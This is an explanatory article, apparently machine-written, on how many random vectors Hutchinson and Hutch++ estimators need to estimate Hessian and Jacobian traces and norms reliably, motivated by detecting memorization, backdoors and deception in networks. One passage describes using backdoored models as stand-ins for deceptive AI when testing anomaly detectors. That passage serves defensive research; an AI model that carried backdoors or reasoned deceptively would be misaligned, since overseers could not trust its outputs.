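# How reliable are cheap randomized estimates of Jacobian and Hessian quantities for detecting anomalous network behavior?

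## What are these quantities, and why are they estimated with random vectors?

A neural network is a function of its input, such as an image or a passage of text, and its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Its derivatives give the rate at which one quantity changes when another changes slightly. The Jacobian is a matrix of first derivatives, and the Hessian is a matrix of second derivatives. Both describe how the network responds to small changes near one point. Researchers have searched them for signs that a network is behaving unusually, for instance by reproducing a training example or responding to a hidden trigger. In a network of practical size, these matrices have too many entries to compute, so researchers multiply them by a few random vectors and estimate summary numbers from the results.

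### The Jacobian and the Hessian

A Jacobian has one row per output and one column per variable. For example, *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) uses the function y = ln(x₁) + x₁x₂ − sin(x₂) at the point x₁ = 2, x₂ = 5. At that point, y rises 5.5 times as fast as x₁ when only x₁ changes, and about 1.72 times as fast as x₂ when only x₂ changes. The function has a single output, so its Jacobian is the single row (5.5, 1.72), which is also its gradient. A second output, such as x₁x₂, would add a second row, (5, 2).

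The Hessian is defined for a function with one output and describes how the gradient changes. In the example, its rows are (−0.25, 1) and (1, −0.96). The diagonal entries are the curvature along each variable alone. The off-diagonal entries, which are always equal in pairs, describe how the slope along one variable changes as the other moves.

For a neural network, one also has to specify which variables the derivatives are taken with respect to. The scalar is usually the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's output is, which depends on both the parameters and the input. Parameter curvature describes how the loss responds to small changes in the weights with the data fixed, and input curvature describes how it responds to small changes in one input with the weights fixed. *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples* (2023) points out that the estimation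 method is nearly the same in both cases. The two matrices differ in size and meaning, however, so a finding about one does not carry over to the other. Because words cannot be changed by tiny amounts, *From Robustness to Improved Generalization and Calibration in Pre-trained Language Models* (Jukić and Šnajder, 2024) differentiates with respect to the embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a language model converts each token.

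### Four ways to summarize a matrix

Detectors use summaries of these matrices rather than their individual entries, and most of these summaries depend on eigenvalues. An eigenvector of a symmetric matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches or flips without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretching factor. For a Hessian, the eigenvalue is the curvature along that direction.

| Quantity | Definition | Value for the example Hessian |
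|---|---|---|
| Trace | Sum of the diagonal entries, equal to the sum of the eigenvalues | −1.21 |
| Frobenius norm | Square root of the sum of all squared entries | 1.73 |
| Largest eigenvalue | Greatest curvature along any direction | 0.46 |
| Spectrum | All the eigenvalues | 0.46 and −1.67 |

Researchers use the trace of the parameter Hessian to measure overall sharpness, meaning how steeply the loss climbs when the weights change slightly. They have long hoped that flatter solutions perform better on new data. One weakness of the trace, as the table shows, is that positive and negative curvatures partly cancel in the sum. *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) therefore treats the trace as a valid indicator of sharpness where the Hessian is positive definite (every eigenvalue is positive).

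The Frobenius norm avoids the cancellation because squaring removes the signs. For a symmetric matrix, the squared norm equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues. Work on memorized images uses the norm because the size of the curvature around an image matters there more than its sign. The norm of a Jacobian with respect to the input measures how strongly the outputs react to small changes in that input. Jukić and Šnajder relate the norm to the greatest stretch the matrix applies to any direction. For a matrix of rank r (the number of independent directions it acts on), that stretch is at most the Frobenius norm and at least the norm divided by √r. A large norm can thus come from one extremely sensitive direction or from many mildly sensitive ones.

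The largest eigenvalue of the parameter Hessian has the clearest link to something observable. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) explains that in plain gradient descent, a step overshoots and the loss rises once the learning rate exceeds roughly 2 divided by this eigenvalue. An eigenvalue of 200 would put the limit at 0.01. This limit could help detect failing runs, but an alarm that went off whenever a run came close to it would also flag normal ones, because with a constant learning rate the eigenvalue tends to climb until the run reaches the limit and then hover there while training continues.

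A single eigenvalue leaves out millions of others. *PyHessian* (Yao, Gholami et al., 2019), which presents a software package for these computations, warns that the top eigenvalues may not represent the loss landscape of a typical network, so the package also estimates the whole spectrum. A typical loss Hessian has a few large eigenvalues, called outliers, and a bulk of very many near zero. The bulk's directions are called flat because the weights can move along them with hardly any effect on the loss.

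### Multiplying by a matrix that nobody writes down

A network with 10 million parameters, which is small by current standards, has a parameter Hessian with 10¹⁴ entries. Storing them at four bytes each would take 400 terabytes. A model with 7 billion parameters has a Hessian with about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. Input Hessians are smaller. A color image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values, so its input Hessian has about 151 million entries. These fit in a computer's memory, but computing them takes thousands of passes through the network for each image.

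Estimation is possible because multiplying the matrix by one vector takes little compute. Automatic differentiation applies the chain rule to each elementary operation of a program as it runs. Forward mode computes every intermediate value together with its rate of change in a chosen direction v. As Baydin and colleagues explain, one forward pass then yields the Jacobian times v. Reverse mode, which generalizes the backpropagation used to train networks, works from the outputs back to the inputs and yields a row vector times the Jacobian in one backward pass.

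Multiplying the Hessian H by a fixed vector v requires a second differentiation. Let g be the gradient of the loss. The product g·v is a single number, so the computer can differentiate it, and because v does not change, the result is exactly Hv. In the two-variable example with v = (1, 1), g·v is 1/x₁ + x₂ + x₁ − cos(x₂). Its derivatives at (2, 5) are 0.75 and 0.04, which are the row sums of the Hessian.

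Yao and colleagues say that a Hessian-vector product takes about as much computation as one gradient backpropagation. In timings published by ICLR Blogposts, it took somewhat longer. With the JAX library, a product took two to three times as long as a gradient on an image network, a vision transformer and the language model BERT. With PyTorch, it took four to five times as long on the two transformers. Even at five times as long, ten products take about as much time as fifty gradients, while the full Hessian of the 10-million-parameter network would need 10 million products, one for each column.

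The Hessian is still hard to measure in large language models. Kalra and colleagues note that the fast attention routines in modern training code often lack second derivatives, and that iterative methods for finding the largest eigenvalue can need hundreds of Hessian-vector products. They find that most studies stop at around 10 million parameters for these reasons. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) similarly computes the true largest eigenvalue for a 14-million-parameter model, but uses a substitute based on perturbing the weights for models with billions of parameters. Where second derivatives are available, the standard method works on transformers. *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (2026) differentiates twice, averages over random vectors to estimate the trace, and uses the same held-out batches of text for every model so that the data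 can't cause differences between them.

### The Hutchinson identity

Suppose a researcher can multiply by a matrix A but cannot see its entries. Multiplying by a vector with a 1 in one position and 0 elsewhere reveals one diagonal entry, so computing the exact trace this way takes as many products as the matrix has columns. Using a few fixed vectors instead is risky because, as Epperly, Kressner and Nakatsukasa (2026) observe in *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing*, for any fixed choice there is some matrix whose important directions barely overlap with the chosen vectors. Random vectors change with each draw, so they don't consistently miss the important directions of any particular matrix.

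Take a test vector z whose entries are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The square of each entry is always 1, and the product of two different entries averages to zero. The average of the matrix zz' is therefore the identity matrix I, and the rest takes three lines:

E[z'Az] = E[tr(Azz')], since a single number is its own trace and tr(BC) = tr(CB);

E[tr(Azz')] = tr(A E[zz']), since A is fixed and averaging is linear;

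tr(A E[zz']) = tr(A I) = tr(A).

The average of z'Az over several test vectors is called the Hutchinson estimator, though Epperly and colleagues credit the modern form to Girard in 1987, followed by Hutchinson in 1989, with earlier versions in quantum physics. Vectors with normally distributed entries also satisfy the identity, as do random vectors of length √n, where n is the number of entries. A test vector of length 1 instead estimates the trace divided by n. This doesn't affect a ranking of inputs of the same size, but it makes comparisons between layers of different widths misleading unless each estimate is multiplied by n.

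On the example Hessian, z'Az can take only two values. The vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1) give 0.79, and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) give −3.21. The two values average −1.21, which is the trace, but each draw misses the trace by 2, and half of all draws have the wrong sign. The identity guarantees that the average over all possible vectors equals the trace, but it doesn't limit how far an average over a few vectors can be from it.

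The same method estimates the squared Frobenius norm. For a Jacobian J, the squared length of Jz equals z'(J'J)z, so its average, E||Jz||², is the trace of J'J. That trace is the sum of the squared entries of J, which is the squared Frobenius norm. The same holds for a Hessian. In the example, ||Hz||² is 0.56 for one vector and 5.40 for the other. The average is 2.98, and its square root is the 1.73 in the table. *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links* (2024) applies this formula to the input curvature of individual images with ten random-sign vectors. Instead of differentiating a second time, it computes the gradient at the image and at a point a short step away, and uses the difference.

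### What an alarm can be about

A score built from these quantities can describe one input, one trained model or one training run. An input's score is compared with scores for other inputs to the same model. Researchers have tried this on memorized training examples, machine-written text, inputs that differ in kind from the training data, and adversarial inputs, which someone has altered slightly to cause an error. A trained model's score is compared with those of other models, usually to find a backdoor, which is behavior trained into a model that appears only when a particular trigger is present. A training run's score is tracked over time and might help predict instability or the point where the model starts to copy its data. A check on a finished model happens once, so it can use thousands of matrix-vector products, whereas a check on every input to a deployed system can use very few.

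Deception is the most ambitious target and the hardest to test. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, try to flag outputs produced by abnormal internal processing, even when the outputs look correct. They explain that researchers use backdoors as a substitute for deception because they cannot reliably obtain models that reason deceptively in natural settings. With a planted trigger, the experimenter knows exactly which cases are anomalous. However, success on backdoors does not show that a method would also find deception that nobody planted.

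Two measures of success recur in these experiments. A detector raises an alarm when a score passes some threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of normal cases that pass it. The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen anomalous case scores above a randomly chosen normal one. Three anomalous and four normal cases form twelve such pairs, so if the anomalous case scores higher in nine of them, the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A detector with a high AUROC can still be impractical, since a false-alarm rate of 1 percent produces 10,000 alarms for every million normal inputs.

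Such a detector is trustworthy if the estimate is close enough to the true trace, norm or eigenvalue, and if the true value differs between normal and anomalous cases. Using more random vectors improves only the accuracy of the estimate. A crude estimate may be good enough if anomalous cases score ten times as high as normal ones. But even an exact value may be useless, in part because rescaling the parameters can change the trace and the largest eigenvalue of the ordinary Hessian without changing how well the model generalizes (*How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, 2026). For example, suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, with loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give identical outputs for every input, but the trace of the Hessian is 2 for the first pair and about 100 for the second.

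Whether a score is useful can also depend on whether it describes many inputs together or a single input. Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* that input curvature averaged over many images tracked the onset of copying in image generators, but the curvature of an individual image did not predict how often the model copied it.

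## How many random vectors does a trustworthy trace or norm estimate need?

The error of a Hutchinson estimate depends on how much z'Az varies from one test vector z to the next. Averaging over s independent vectors divides the variance by s, so the typical error falls only as 1/√s. Halving the error takes four times as many vectors, and Epperly and colleagues point out that one more correct digit takes about a hundred times as many. The number of vectors needed for a good estimate therefore depends mainly on the variance for a single vector, which differs enormously between matrices.

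### The variance for a single test vector

Let A be a symmetric matrix with n rows, T its trace, F its Frobenius norm and D the sum of its squared diagonal entries. The variance of z'Az depends on the distribution of the random vector z. The last column gives each formula's value for the two-variable example Hessian, whose trace is −1.21.

| Test vector | Variance of z'Az | Standard deviation in the example |
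|---|---|---|
| Independent standard normal entries | 2F² | 2.44 |
| Random signs | 2(F² − D) | 2.00 |
| Random direction, length √n | 2n/(n + 2) × (F² − T²/n) | 1.50 |

Avron and Toledo (2011) prove the first formula in *Randomized Algorithms for Estimating the Trace*. A symmetric matrix A has n perpendicular eigenvectors. If y₁, …, yₙ are the components of z along them and λ₁, …, λₙ are the eigenvalues, then z'Az = λ₁y₁² + … + λₙyₙ². A vector of independent standard normal entries has the same distribution in every rotated coordinate system, so the components are also independent standard normal numbers. The square of such a number has variance 2, so the variance of the sum is 2(λ₁² + … + λₙ²), which equals 2F².

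With random signs, each diagonal entry of A appears in z'Az multiplied by zᵢ², which is always 1, so the diagonal contributes exactly the trace on every draw. Each pair of off-diagonal entries contributes 2Aᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ. The product zᵢzⱼ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the products for different pairs are uncorrelated, so the variance is the sum of 4Aᵢⱼ² over all pairs. This is twice the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries, or 2(F² − D). The example Hessian has one such pair, with value 1, so every draw missed the trace by exactly 2 and the variance is 4.

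The third formula reflects the fixed length of the vector. Adding a constant c to every eigenvalue changes z'Az by c times the squared length of z. If that squared length is always n, the change is cn and adds no randomness, so the eigenvalues affect the variance only through their spread around their mean. A vector with normal entries has a random length, which adds noise even when all the eigenvalues are equal.

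Epperly (2025), in *Make the Most of What You Have*, advises against normal entries for plain trace estimation because they always give the largest variance of the three. Random signs are better for a matrix with a heavy diagonal. Random directions have the smallest worst-case variance over all symmetric matrices of a given Frobenius norm. Epperly also warns against measuring the curvature along a few randomly chosen parameters and scaling up. If all entries of the matrix have a size of about 1 and the diagonal entries have mixed signs, the variance of this method grows as n³, against n² for the others. Matching a single random-sign vector can then take n measurements, which would be enough to compute the trace exactly.

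For a large loss Hessian, the choice among the three kinds of vector often matters little. If each outlier direction involves very many parameters, no diagonal entry is large, and both D and T²/n are tiny fractions of F². The calculations below use 2F², which is not an underestimate for any of the three.

### Relative error and the effective rank

An error of 200 is minor if the trace is 10,000, but it makes the estimate useless if the trace is 10. The relative standard error of an estimate from one vector is its standard deviation divided by the trace, or √2 × F/T. If we define the effective rank as r = T²/F², the relative standard error of an average over s vectors is √(2/(sr)).

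For a positive semidefinite matrix (one with no negative eigenvalues), r lies between 1 and n and is roughly the number of eigenvalues that share the trace. If k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, then r = k. A single value of z'Az is a weighted sum of random squares, one for each eigenvalue, so it already averages over many terms when many eigenvalues are comparable. One vector applied to a matrix of effective rank 90 therefore gives about the same accuracy as 90 vectors applied to a matrix of effective rank 1.

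The number of parameters does not appear in this formula. Adding a billion zero eigenvalues to a matrix changes neither T nor F, so the error stays the same. Each matrix-vector product takes more compute in a larger network, but the estimate requires more products only if the trace becomes concentrated in fewer eigenvalues.

When the average is close to normally distributed, 95 percent of estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the truth. Setting 1.96 × √(2/(sr)) equal to 0.05 gives s = 3,073/r, the number of vectors with normal entries needed for an error of at most 5 percent with 95 percent confidence.

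Suppose a network has 10 million parameters, and its loss Hessian has ten outlier eigenvalues of 50 while the rest are all 0.0001. The outliers add 500 to the trace and the rest add 1,000, so the trace is 1,500. The squared Frobenius norm is 10 × 50² = 25,000, plus 0.1 from the small eigenvalues, so F is about 158. A trace estimate from one vector has a standard deviation of √2 × 158, or about 224, which is 15 percent of the trace. The effective rank is 1,500²/25,000 = 90, so the estimate needs 3,073/90, or about 35, vectors.

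Other matrices of the same size give very different answers:

| Matrix with 10 million rows | Trace | Frobenius norm | Effective rank | Relative error of one vector | Vectors for 5% error at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 10,000,000 | 3,162 | 10,000,000 | 0.045% | 1 |
| Ten outliers of 50, bulk of 0.0001 | 1,500 | 158 | 90 | 15% | 35 |
| One nonzero eigenvalue of 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1 | 141% | about 3,070 |
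| Ten outliers of 50, bulk of −0.0000485 | 15 | 158 | 0.009 | 1,490% | about 340,000 |

In the second row, the bulk contributes 1,000, or two thirds of the trace, but a single-vector estimate of that share has a standard deviation of only about 0.45. The ten outliers account for nearly all of the error, with a standard deviation of 224. Two newer algorithms, Hutch++ and XTrace, exploit this imbalance by handling the dominant directions separately.

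The matrix in the third row is hard because each value of z'Az is 1,500 times the square of a single standard normal variable. About half the time, the estimate from one vector is less than half the true trace. Random signs don't necessarily help. Avron and Toledo's hard case is the matrix filled with ones, which has one eigenvalue of n and the rest zero. Its trace is n, but the variance of the estimate under random signs is 2(n² − n), so the relative error of one vector is again about 141 percent.

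### Sample sizes with a guarantee

The rule s = 3,073/r assumes that the average is nearly normal, and it requires the effective rank, which the researcher usually doesn't know. Assuming near-normality is safe for the Hessian with ten outliers, since 35 vectors and ten outliers together give 350 independent squares, but a general guarantee has to hold without that assumption.

Chebyshev's inequality converts any variance into an error guarantee. With 2/(rδε²) vectors, or 178 in the example, the relative error exceeds ε with probability at most δ. The drawback is that this count grows in proportion to 1/δ. If a monitor scores a million inputs and every score has to be within the tolerance, the simplest approach is to divide δ by a million, which multiplies the count by a million.

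Avron and Toledo were the first to prove bounds in which δ appears only inside a logarithm. They showed that for any positive semidefinite matrix, 20 ln(2/δ)/ε² vectors with normal entries are enough, as are 6 ln(2k/δ)/ε² vectors of random signs, where k is the rank of the matrix. Such a bound grows less than fivefold when the monitor has to get a million scores right instead of one.

These results appeared to reverse the ranking by variance, and Avron and Toledo suggested that minimum-variance estimators may not be the best. But their own experiments showed no considerable difference between normal entries and random signs. *Improved bounds on sample size for implicit matrix trace estimators* (Roosta-Khorasani and Ascher, 2014) then removed the rank from the random-sign bound, reducing it to 6 ln(2/δ)/ε², and lowered the bound for normal entries to 8 ln(2/δ)/ε². For a matrix of rank 10 million,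 the random-sign bound for 5 percent error at 95 percent confidence fell from about 47,500 vectors to about 8,850. Random signs now had the smaller bound, so the earlier ranking of the bounds was a result of how they were proved and gives no reason to prefer normal entries.

A bound that holds for every positive semidefinite matrix must cover the rank-one case, so it calls for far more vectors than most other matrices need. Roosta-Khorasani and Ascher therefore also prove bounds that depend on the matrix. For vectors with normal entries, the count can be multiplied by L/T, where L is the largest eigenvalue. In the example this factor is 50/1,500, or one thirtieth. For random signs, their bound depends on each column's ratio of summed squared off-diagonal entries to the squared diagonal entry. It improves on the general bound only if that ratio is below 3 in every column, so it overstates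 the count when a few columns have much higher ratios than the rest.

Cortinovis and Kressner (2020), in *On randomized trace estimates for indefinite matrices with an application to determinants*, drop the requirement that the eigenvalues be nonnegative. For s vectors with normal entries, they show that the probability of an absolute error of a or more is at most

2 exp(−sa² / (4F² + 4aL)),

where L is now the largest eigenvalue in absolute value. The term 4F² alone would give the tail of a normal distribution with variance 2F²/s. The term 4aL allows for the heavier tail that appears when a single eigenvalue dominates. Solving for s gives 4(F² + aL) ln(2/δ)/a² vectors. In the example, 5 percent of the trace is a = 75.

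| Basis for the count (normal entries) | Formula | Vectors in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Avron and Toledo, any positive semidefinite matrix | 20 ln(2/δ)/ε² | 29,500 |
| Roosta-Khorasani and Ascher, any positive semidefinite matrix | 8 ln(2/δ)/ε² | 11,800 |
| Roosta-Khorasani and Ascher, using L/T | 8(L/T) ln(2/δ)/ε² | 394 |
| Chebyshev's inequality | 2/(rδε²) | 178 |
| Cortinovis and Kressner, any symmetric matrix | 4(F² + aL) ln(2/δ)/a² | 76 |
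| Normal approximation | 3,073/r | 35 |

All six rows concern the same Hessian and the same accuracy. The counts differ only because the lower rows use more information about the matrix. A researcher who knows only that the matrix is positive semidefinite must use the worst-case number of vectors or measure F during the estimation.

### When positive and negative curvature cancel

The last matrix in the earlier table differs from the worked example only in its bulk. Each bulk eigenvalue is −0.0000485, so together they subtract 485 from the outliers' 500 and leave a trace of 15. The Frobenius norm hardly changes, because the bulk contributes almost nothing to it. The estimate from a single test vector therefore still has a standard deviation of about 224, and averaging 35 such estimates still gives a standard error of about 38.

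That standard error is now two and a half times the trace, so about 35 percent of such estimates would come out negative, although the true trace is positive. Getting within 5 percent of the trace would take about 340,000 vectors. Computing the trace exactly takes 10 million products, so randomization would reduce the number of products by a factor of only about 29.

Cortinovis and Kressner call a relative-error bound unrealistic for indefinite matrices, because the estimate can have error even when the trace is zero. They aim for a fixed absolute error instead. Earlier bounds on the number of random vectors grew with the square of the matrix dimension n, which made them worse than reading off the whole diagonal. Their bound grows at most in proportion to n when the largest eigenvalue stays fixed.

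They also show that this growth is sometimes unavoidable. Their example is an n-by-n diagonal matrix with half its diagonal entries equal to 1 and half equal to −1, so its trace is zero and its Frobenius norm is √n. For 10 million rows and 100 random vectors with normal entries, their bound gives a less than 0.2 percent chance that the estimate is within 1 of the true trace. Random signs would give exactly zero here, but only because the matrix is diagonal. Replacing each pair of diagonal entries 1 and −1 with a 2-by-2 block that has 0 on the diagonal and 1 off it leaves the eigenvalues unchanged, but random signs then do as badly as normal entries.

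The number of random vectors needed can therefore still depend on dimension, through the Frobenius norm F. Adding zero eigenvalues to a matrix changes neither F nor the trace T, but adding large positive and negative eigenvalues that sum to zero raises F and leaves T unchanged.

At a local minimum of the loss, the parameter Hessian has no negative eigenvalues, so the counts for positive semidefinite matrices apply. A Hessian computed in the middle of training, or with respect to an input, can have negative eigenvalues.

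The matrix-vector products used to estimate a trace can also be used to check for cancellation between positive and negative eigenvalues. Once Hz is available, ||Hz||² takes almost no extra computation, and its average estimates F², the squared Frobenius norm. A positive semidefinite matrix has a trace at least as large as its Frobenius norm, so an estimated trace of 15 with an estimated norm of 158 is strong evidence of cancellation, and the relative error of the trace estimate is probably large.

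### Why squared norms are safer

The squared Frobenius norm of a Jacobian J is the trace of J'J. For any vector v, v'J'Jv equals ||Jv||², which cannot be negative, so J'J has no negative eigenvalues to cancel positive ones in the trace, and its effective rank is at least 1. About 3,070 vectors with normal entries are therefore enough to estimate the squared norm to within 5 percent at 95 percent confidence, however large the network is. The relative error of the norm is about half that of its square, so estimating the norm to the same accuracy takes at most about 770 vectors.

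The trace of a Jacobian has no such protection. Epperly notes that continuous normalizing flows, a type of generative model, use the trace of a square Jacobian to track how likely a sample is. This Jacobian, A, usually isn't symmetric, but z'Az depends only on its symmetric part, (A + A')/2, which can have eigenvalues of both signs.

Estimating a Hessian's norm is as safe as estimating a Jacobian's, but squaring the eigenvalues makes the large ones dominate even more. In the worked example, the squared Hessian has ten eigenvalues of 2,500 and a bulk of eigenvalues at 0.00000001, so its effective rank is 10, down from 90 for the Hessian itself. Estimating the norm to within 5 percent takes about 77 vectors, compared with 35 for the trace. If the bulk turns negative, the norm still takes 77 vectors, but the trace takes 340,000.

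The rank of J'J is at most the number of outputs, so the effective rank is at most 10 for a classifier with ten classes. Roosta-Khorasani and Ascher prove a lower limit on the number of vectors with normal entries needed for a matrix of a given rank. For this accuracy, the limit is roughly 3,070 divided by the rank, or about 307 vectors for the classifier's squared norm. Ten backward passes, one for each output, would give the full Jacobian and hence the exact norm. Random vectors save work when the output is large, such as a hidden layer with thousands of activations, or when a rough answer is enough.

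A rough norm estimate needs very few random vectors. Epperly and colleagues show that one vector with normal entries gives the Frobenius norm of any matrix to within a factor of ten at least 92 percent of the time. Two vectors raise this to 99 percent and three to 99.9 percent. By the same bounds, ten vectors give the norm to within a factor of two at least 98 percent of the time. *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links* uses ten random-sign vectors per image. By the variance formula, the relative standard error of the squared norm is then at most 45 percent, or at most 14 percent if the effective rank is 10.

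Very small samples also bias norm estimates downward. The average of ||Jz||² equals the squared norm, but the square root of a noisy estimate is too low on average. With one vector of normal entries and a rank-one Jacobian, the estimated norm averages 80 percent of the true one. Averaging such estimates over thousands of inputs doesn't remove the bias. To remove it, one can average the squared estimates before taking the root, but this gives the root mean square of the norms rather than their mean.

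### Computing an error bar from the same vectors

Since the effective rank is usually unknown, researchers have to estimate the error from the sampled values. Epperly and colleagues give the standard method. Let tᵢ be the value of z'Az for the i-th vector and t̄ the average over all s vectors. The estimated variance of t̄ is the sum of (tᵢ − t̄)² divided by s(s − 1), and its square root is the standard error. The standard error accounts only for the randomness of the test vectors, not for any error from evaluating the loss on a small batch of data.

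Suppose five vectors applied to the worked example give 1,290, 1,420, 1,450, 1,610 and 1,880. Their average is 1,530. The squared deviations add up to 205,000, and dividing by 5 × 4 and taking the square root gives an estimated standard error of 101. The true standard error for five vectors is 224/√5 = 100, so this estimate is close by luck.

A standard error computed from five vectors is itself imprecise. Even if the individual values were exactly normal, it would range from 35 to 167 percent of the true standard error in 95 percent of runs. With 35 vectors, the range would be 76 to 124 percent. An interval of 1.96 standard errors on each side, which should contain the true value 95 percent of the time, therefore does so only 88 percent of the time with five vectors. Replacing 1.96 with 2.78, from Student's t-distribution, corrects for this and makes the interval in the example 1,530 ± 281,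 or 18 percent of the estimate on either side.

The correction assumes that the values are normally distributed, but they are skewed when a few eigenvalues dominate. For a rank-one matrix, a single vector with normally distributed entries gives a value below the true trace 68 percent of the time and occasionally gives one far above it. In about one run in seven, all five values fall below the trace. The values in those runs also tend to lie close together, so the error bar is small even though the estimate is too low.

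With random signs, the standard error can fail more completely. On the two-variable Hessian, z'Az has only two possible values, and in one run out of sixteen all five draws give the same value. The computed standard error is then zero, although the estimate is off by 2. A rule that keeps adding vectors until the standard error looks small enough makes this problem worse, because it tends to stop when the standard error is underestimated. Requiring a minimum number of vectors before the rule can stop reduces the risk.

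The squared lengths ||Hz||² give a steadier error bar for the trace estimate than the scatter of the individual values does. Their average estimates F², and the standard error of the trace estimate is at most F × √(2/s). In the worked example, with five vectors of normal entries, this error bar is typically off by about 10 percent and the scatter-based one by a third or more. The advantage shrinks as the effective rank of the squared Hessian approaches 1.

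Persson, Cortinovis and Kressner (2022), in *Improved variants of the Hutch++ algorithm for trace estimation*, show how to guard against an estimate of F² that is too small. For k vectors with normal entries and any matrix, the chance that the estimate falls below αF² is at most the chance that the average of k squared standard normal numbers falls below α. At a 5 percent risk, α is 0.23 for five vectors and 0.39 for ten. Dividing the estimate by α gives an upper bound on F² that holds with at least 95 percent probability, and widens the error bar by a factor of about 2.1 for five vectors and 1.6 for ten.

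A researcher can use this to choose the number of vectors in advance. For an absolute error of a, Persson and colleagues use 4F² ln(2/δ)/a² vectors. This leaves out the term with the largest eigenvalue, but they saw no significant loss in success rates. In the worked example, a trial run of ten vectors would put F² at about 25,000, and dividing by 0.39 raises it to about 63,000. An error of at most 75 with 95 percent confidence then requires about 166 vectors. If the researcher had already known F², 66 would have been enough.

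## Can better algorithms give a more reliable estimate for the same cost?

In the worked example with 10 million parameters, the ten outliers cause nearly all the error in a Hutchinson estimate. Each product Az has 10 million entries, but the plain estimator keeps only the single number z'Az. Newer algorithms use the whole vector Az to find the dominant directions, so the random error comes only from the rest of the matrix.

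### Removing the dominant directions

Meyer, Musco and colleagues (2021), in *Hutch++*, present an algorithm that splits a budget of m matrix-vector products into three equal parts:

1. It multiplies A by m/3 random-sign vectors. Each product stretches the vector along the eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, so the results point mostly in the dominant directions. A standard routine converts them into perpendicular unit vectors, the columns of a matrix Q.
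2. It multiplies A by each column q of Q and adds up the values q'Aq. The sum is the exact trace of the part of A that acts within those directions.
3. It draws m/3 new random vectors, subtracts from each the part that lies along the columns of Q, and averages z'Az over what is left.

The sum of the last two results estimates the trace, because

tr(A) = tr(Q'AQ) + tr((I − QQ')A(I − QQ')).

This identity holds for any set of perpendicular unit vectors, so a poor choice of Q doesn't bias the estimate, though it does increase the variance of the third step.

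In the worked example, multiplying the Hessian by one random vector gives a vector with length about 158 along the outlier directions and only 0.3 along the entire bulk, so slightly more than ten such products are enough to locate the ten outliers. If the algorithm removes them exactly, the Frobenius norm falls from 158 to 0.32, and the error from one random vector falls from about 15 percent of the trace to about 0.03 percent. With 45 products in total, 15 for each of three steps, the standard error is about 0.12, or 0.008 percent of the trace, compared with 33, or 2.2 percent, for the plain estimator with the same number of products.

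The third step is essential. Some earlier methods omitted it and computed only the trace of the dominant part. In the example, they would return about 500 instead of the true 1,500, because they leave out the 1,000 contributed by the bulk.

### From order 1/ε² to order 1/ε

Suppose A is positive semidefinite with trace T, and the algorithm removes its k largest eigenvalues. The next eigenvalue is at most T/k, since the k larger ones add up to at most T. The squares of the remaining eigenvalues therefore add up to at most (T/k) × T, and the Frobenius norm of the remainder is at most T/√k. Averaging over s random vectors divides the error by √s. Since k and s both grow in proportion to the number of matrix-vector products m, the error falls as 1/m instead of 1/√m. Reaching a relative error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε products, while the plain estimator can need on the order of 1/ε².

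Meyer and colleagues show that the standard error is at most 4T/(m − 2) for a version that uses normal entries in the first step and half the budget in the third. The table compares this bound with the plain estimator's error in its worst case, a matrix with one nonzero eigenvalue.

| Standard error, relative to the trace | Products, plain estimator (worst case) | Products, Hutch++ (upper bound) |
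|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 42 |
| 5% | 800 | 82 |
| 1% | 20,000 | 402 |
| 0.1% | 2,000,000 | 4,002 |

The saving is about fivefold at 10 percent error and fiftyfold at 1 percent. This bound doesn't help a monitor that can compute only ten products per input.

No algorithm can improve much on order 1/ε. Meyer and colleagues prove that any method that fixes all its vectors in advance needs at least that many products. A method that uses earlier results to choose later vectors needs at least order 1/(ε log(1/ε)) if the entries of its vectors have limited precision.

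The second proof uses a known result about communication. Two people each hold a list of n signs (±1) and want to know whether the lists agree in slightly more or slightly fewer than half of the positions. They must exchange on the order of n bits to find out. If they arrange their lists as square matrices S and R with √n rows, the trace of (S + R)'(S + R) is 2n + 2(a − d), where a and d are the numbers of positions where the lists agree and disagree. Estimating this trace to a relative error ε of about 1/√n would answer their question. Each matrix-vector product requires them to exchange about √n numbers, so they need about √n = 1/ε products, up to a logarithmic factor.

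An older lower bound of order 1/ε² remains correct, but it applies to algorithms that use only the numbers z'Az. Hutch++ gets below it by using the full vectors Az.

### Flat spectra and indefinite matrices

When no small group of eigenvalues dominates, the first two steps remove almost nothing. Hutch++ then has only a third of its budget left for random sampling, so its error is up to √3 (about 1.7) times that of the plain estimator. This rarely matters, because the plain estimator is already accurate on such matrices. Meyer and colleagues tested this on matrices with 5,000 rows. When the i-th eigenvalue is 1/√i, the Frobenius norm is 2 percent of the trace, and they describe Hutch++ as essentially no worse than the plain method. With eigenvalues of 1/i², the norm is 63 percent of the trace, and removing the dominant directions helps a lot.

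The guarantee is weaker for indefinite matrices because the error bound is a fraction of the sum of the absolute eigenvalues, which can be far larger than the trace. If the bulk eigenvalues in the example are −0.0000485, the trace is 15 but the absolute eigenvalues add up to 985. A 5 percent guarantee would allow an error of 49, more than three times the trace.

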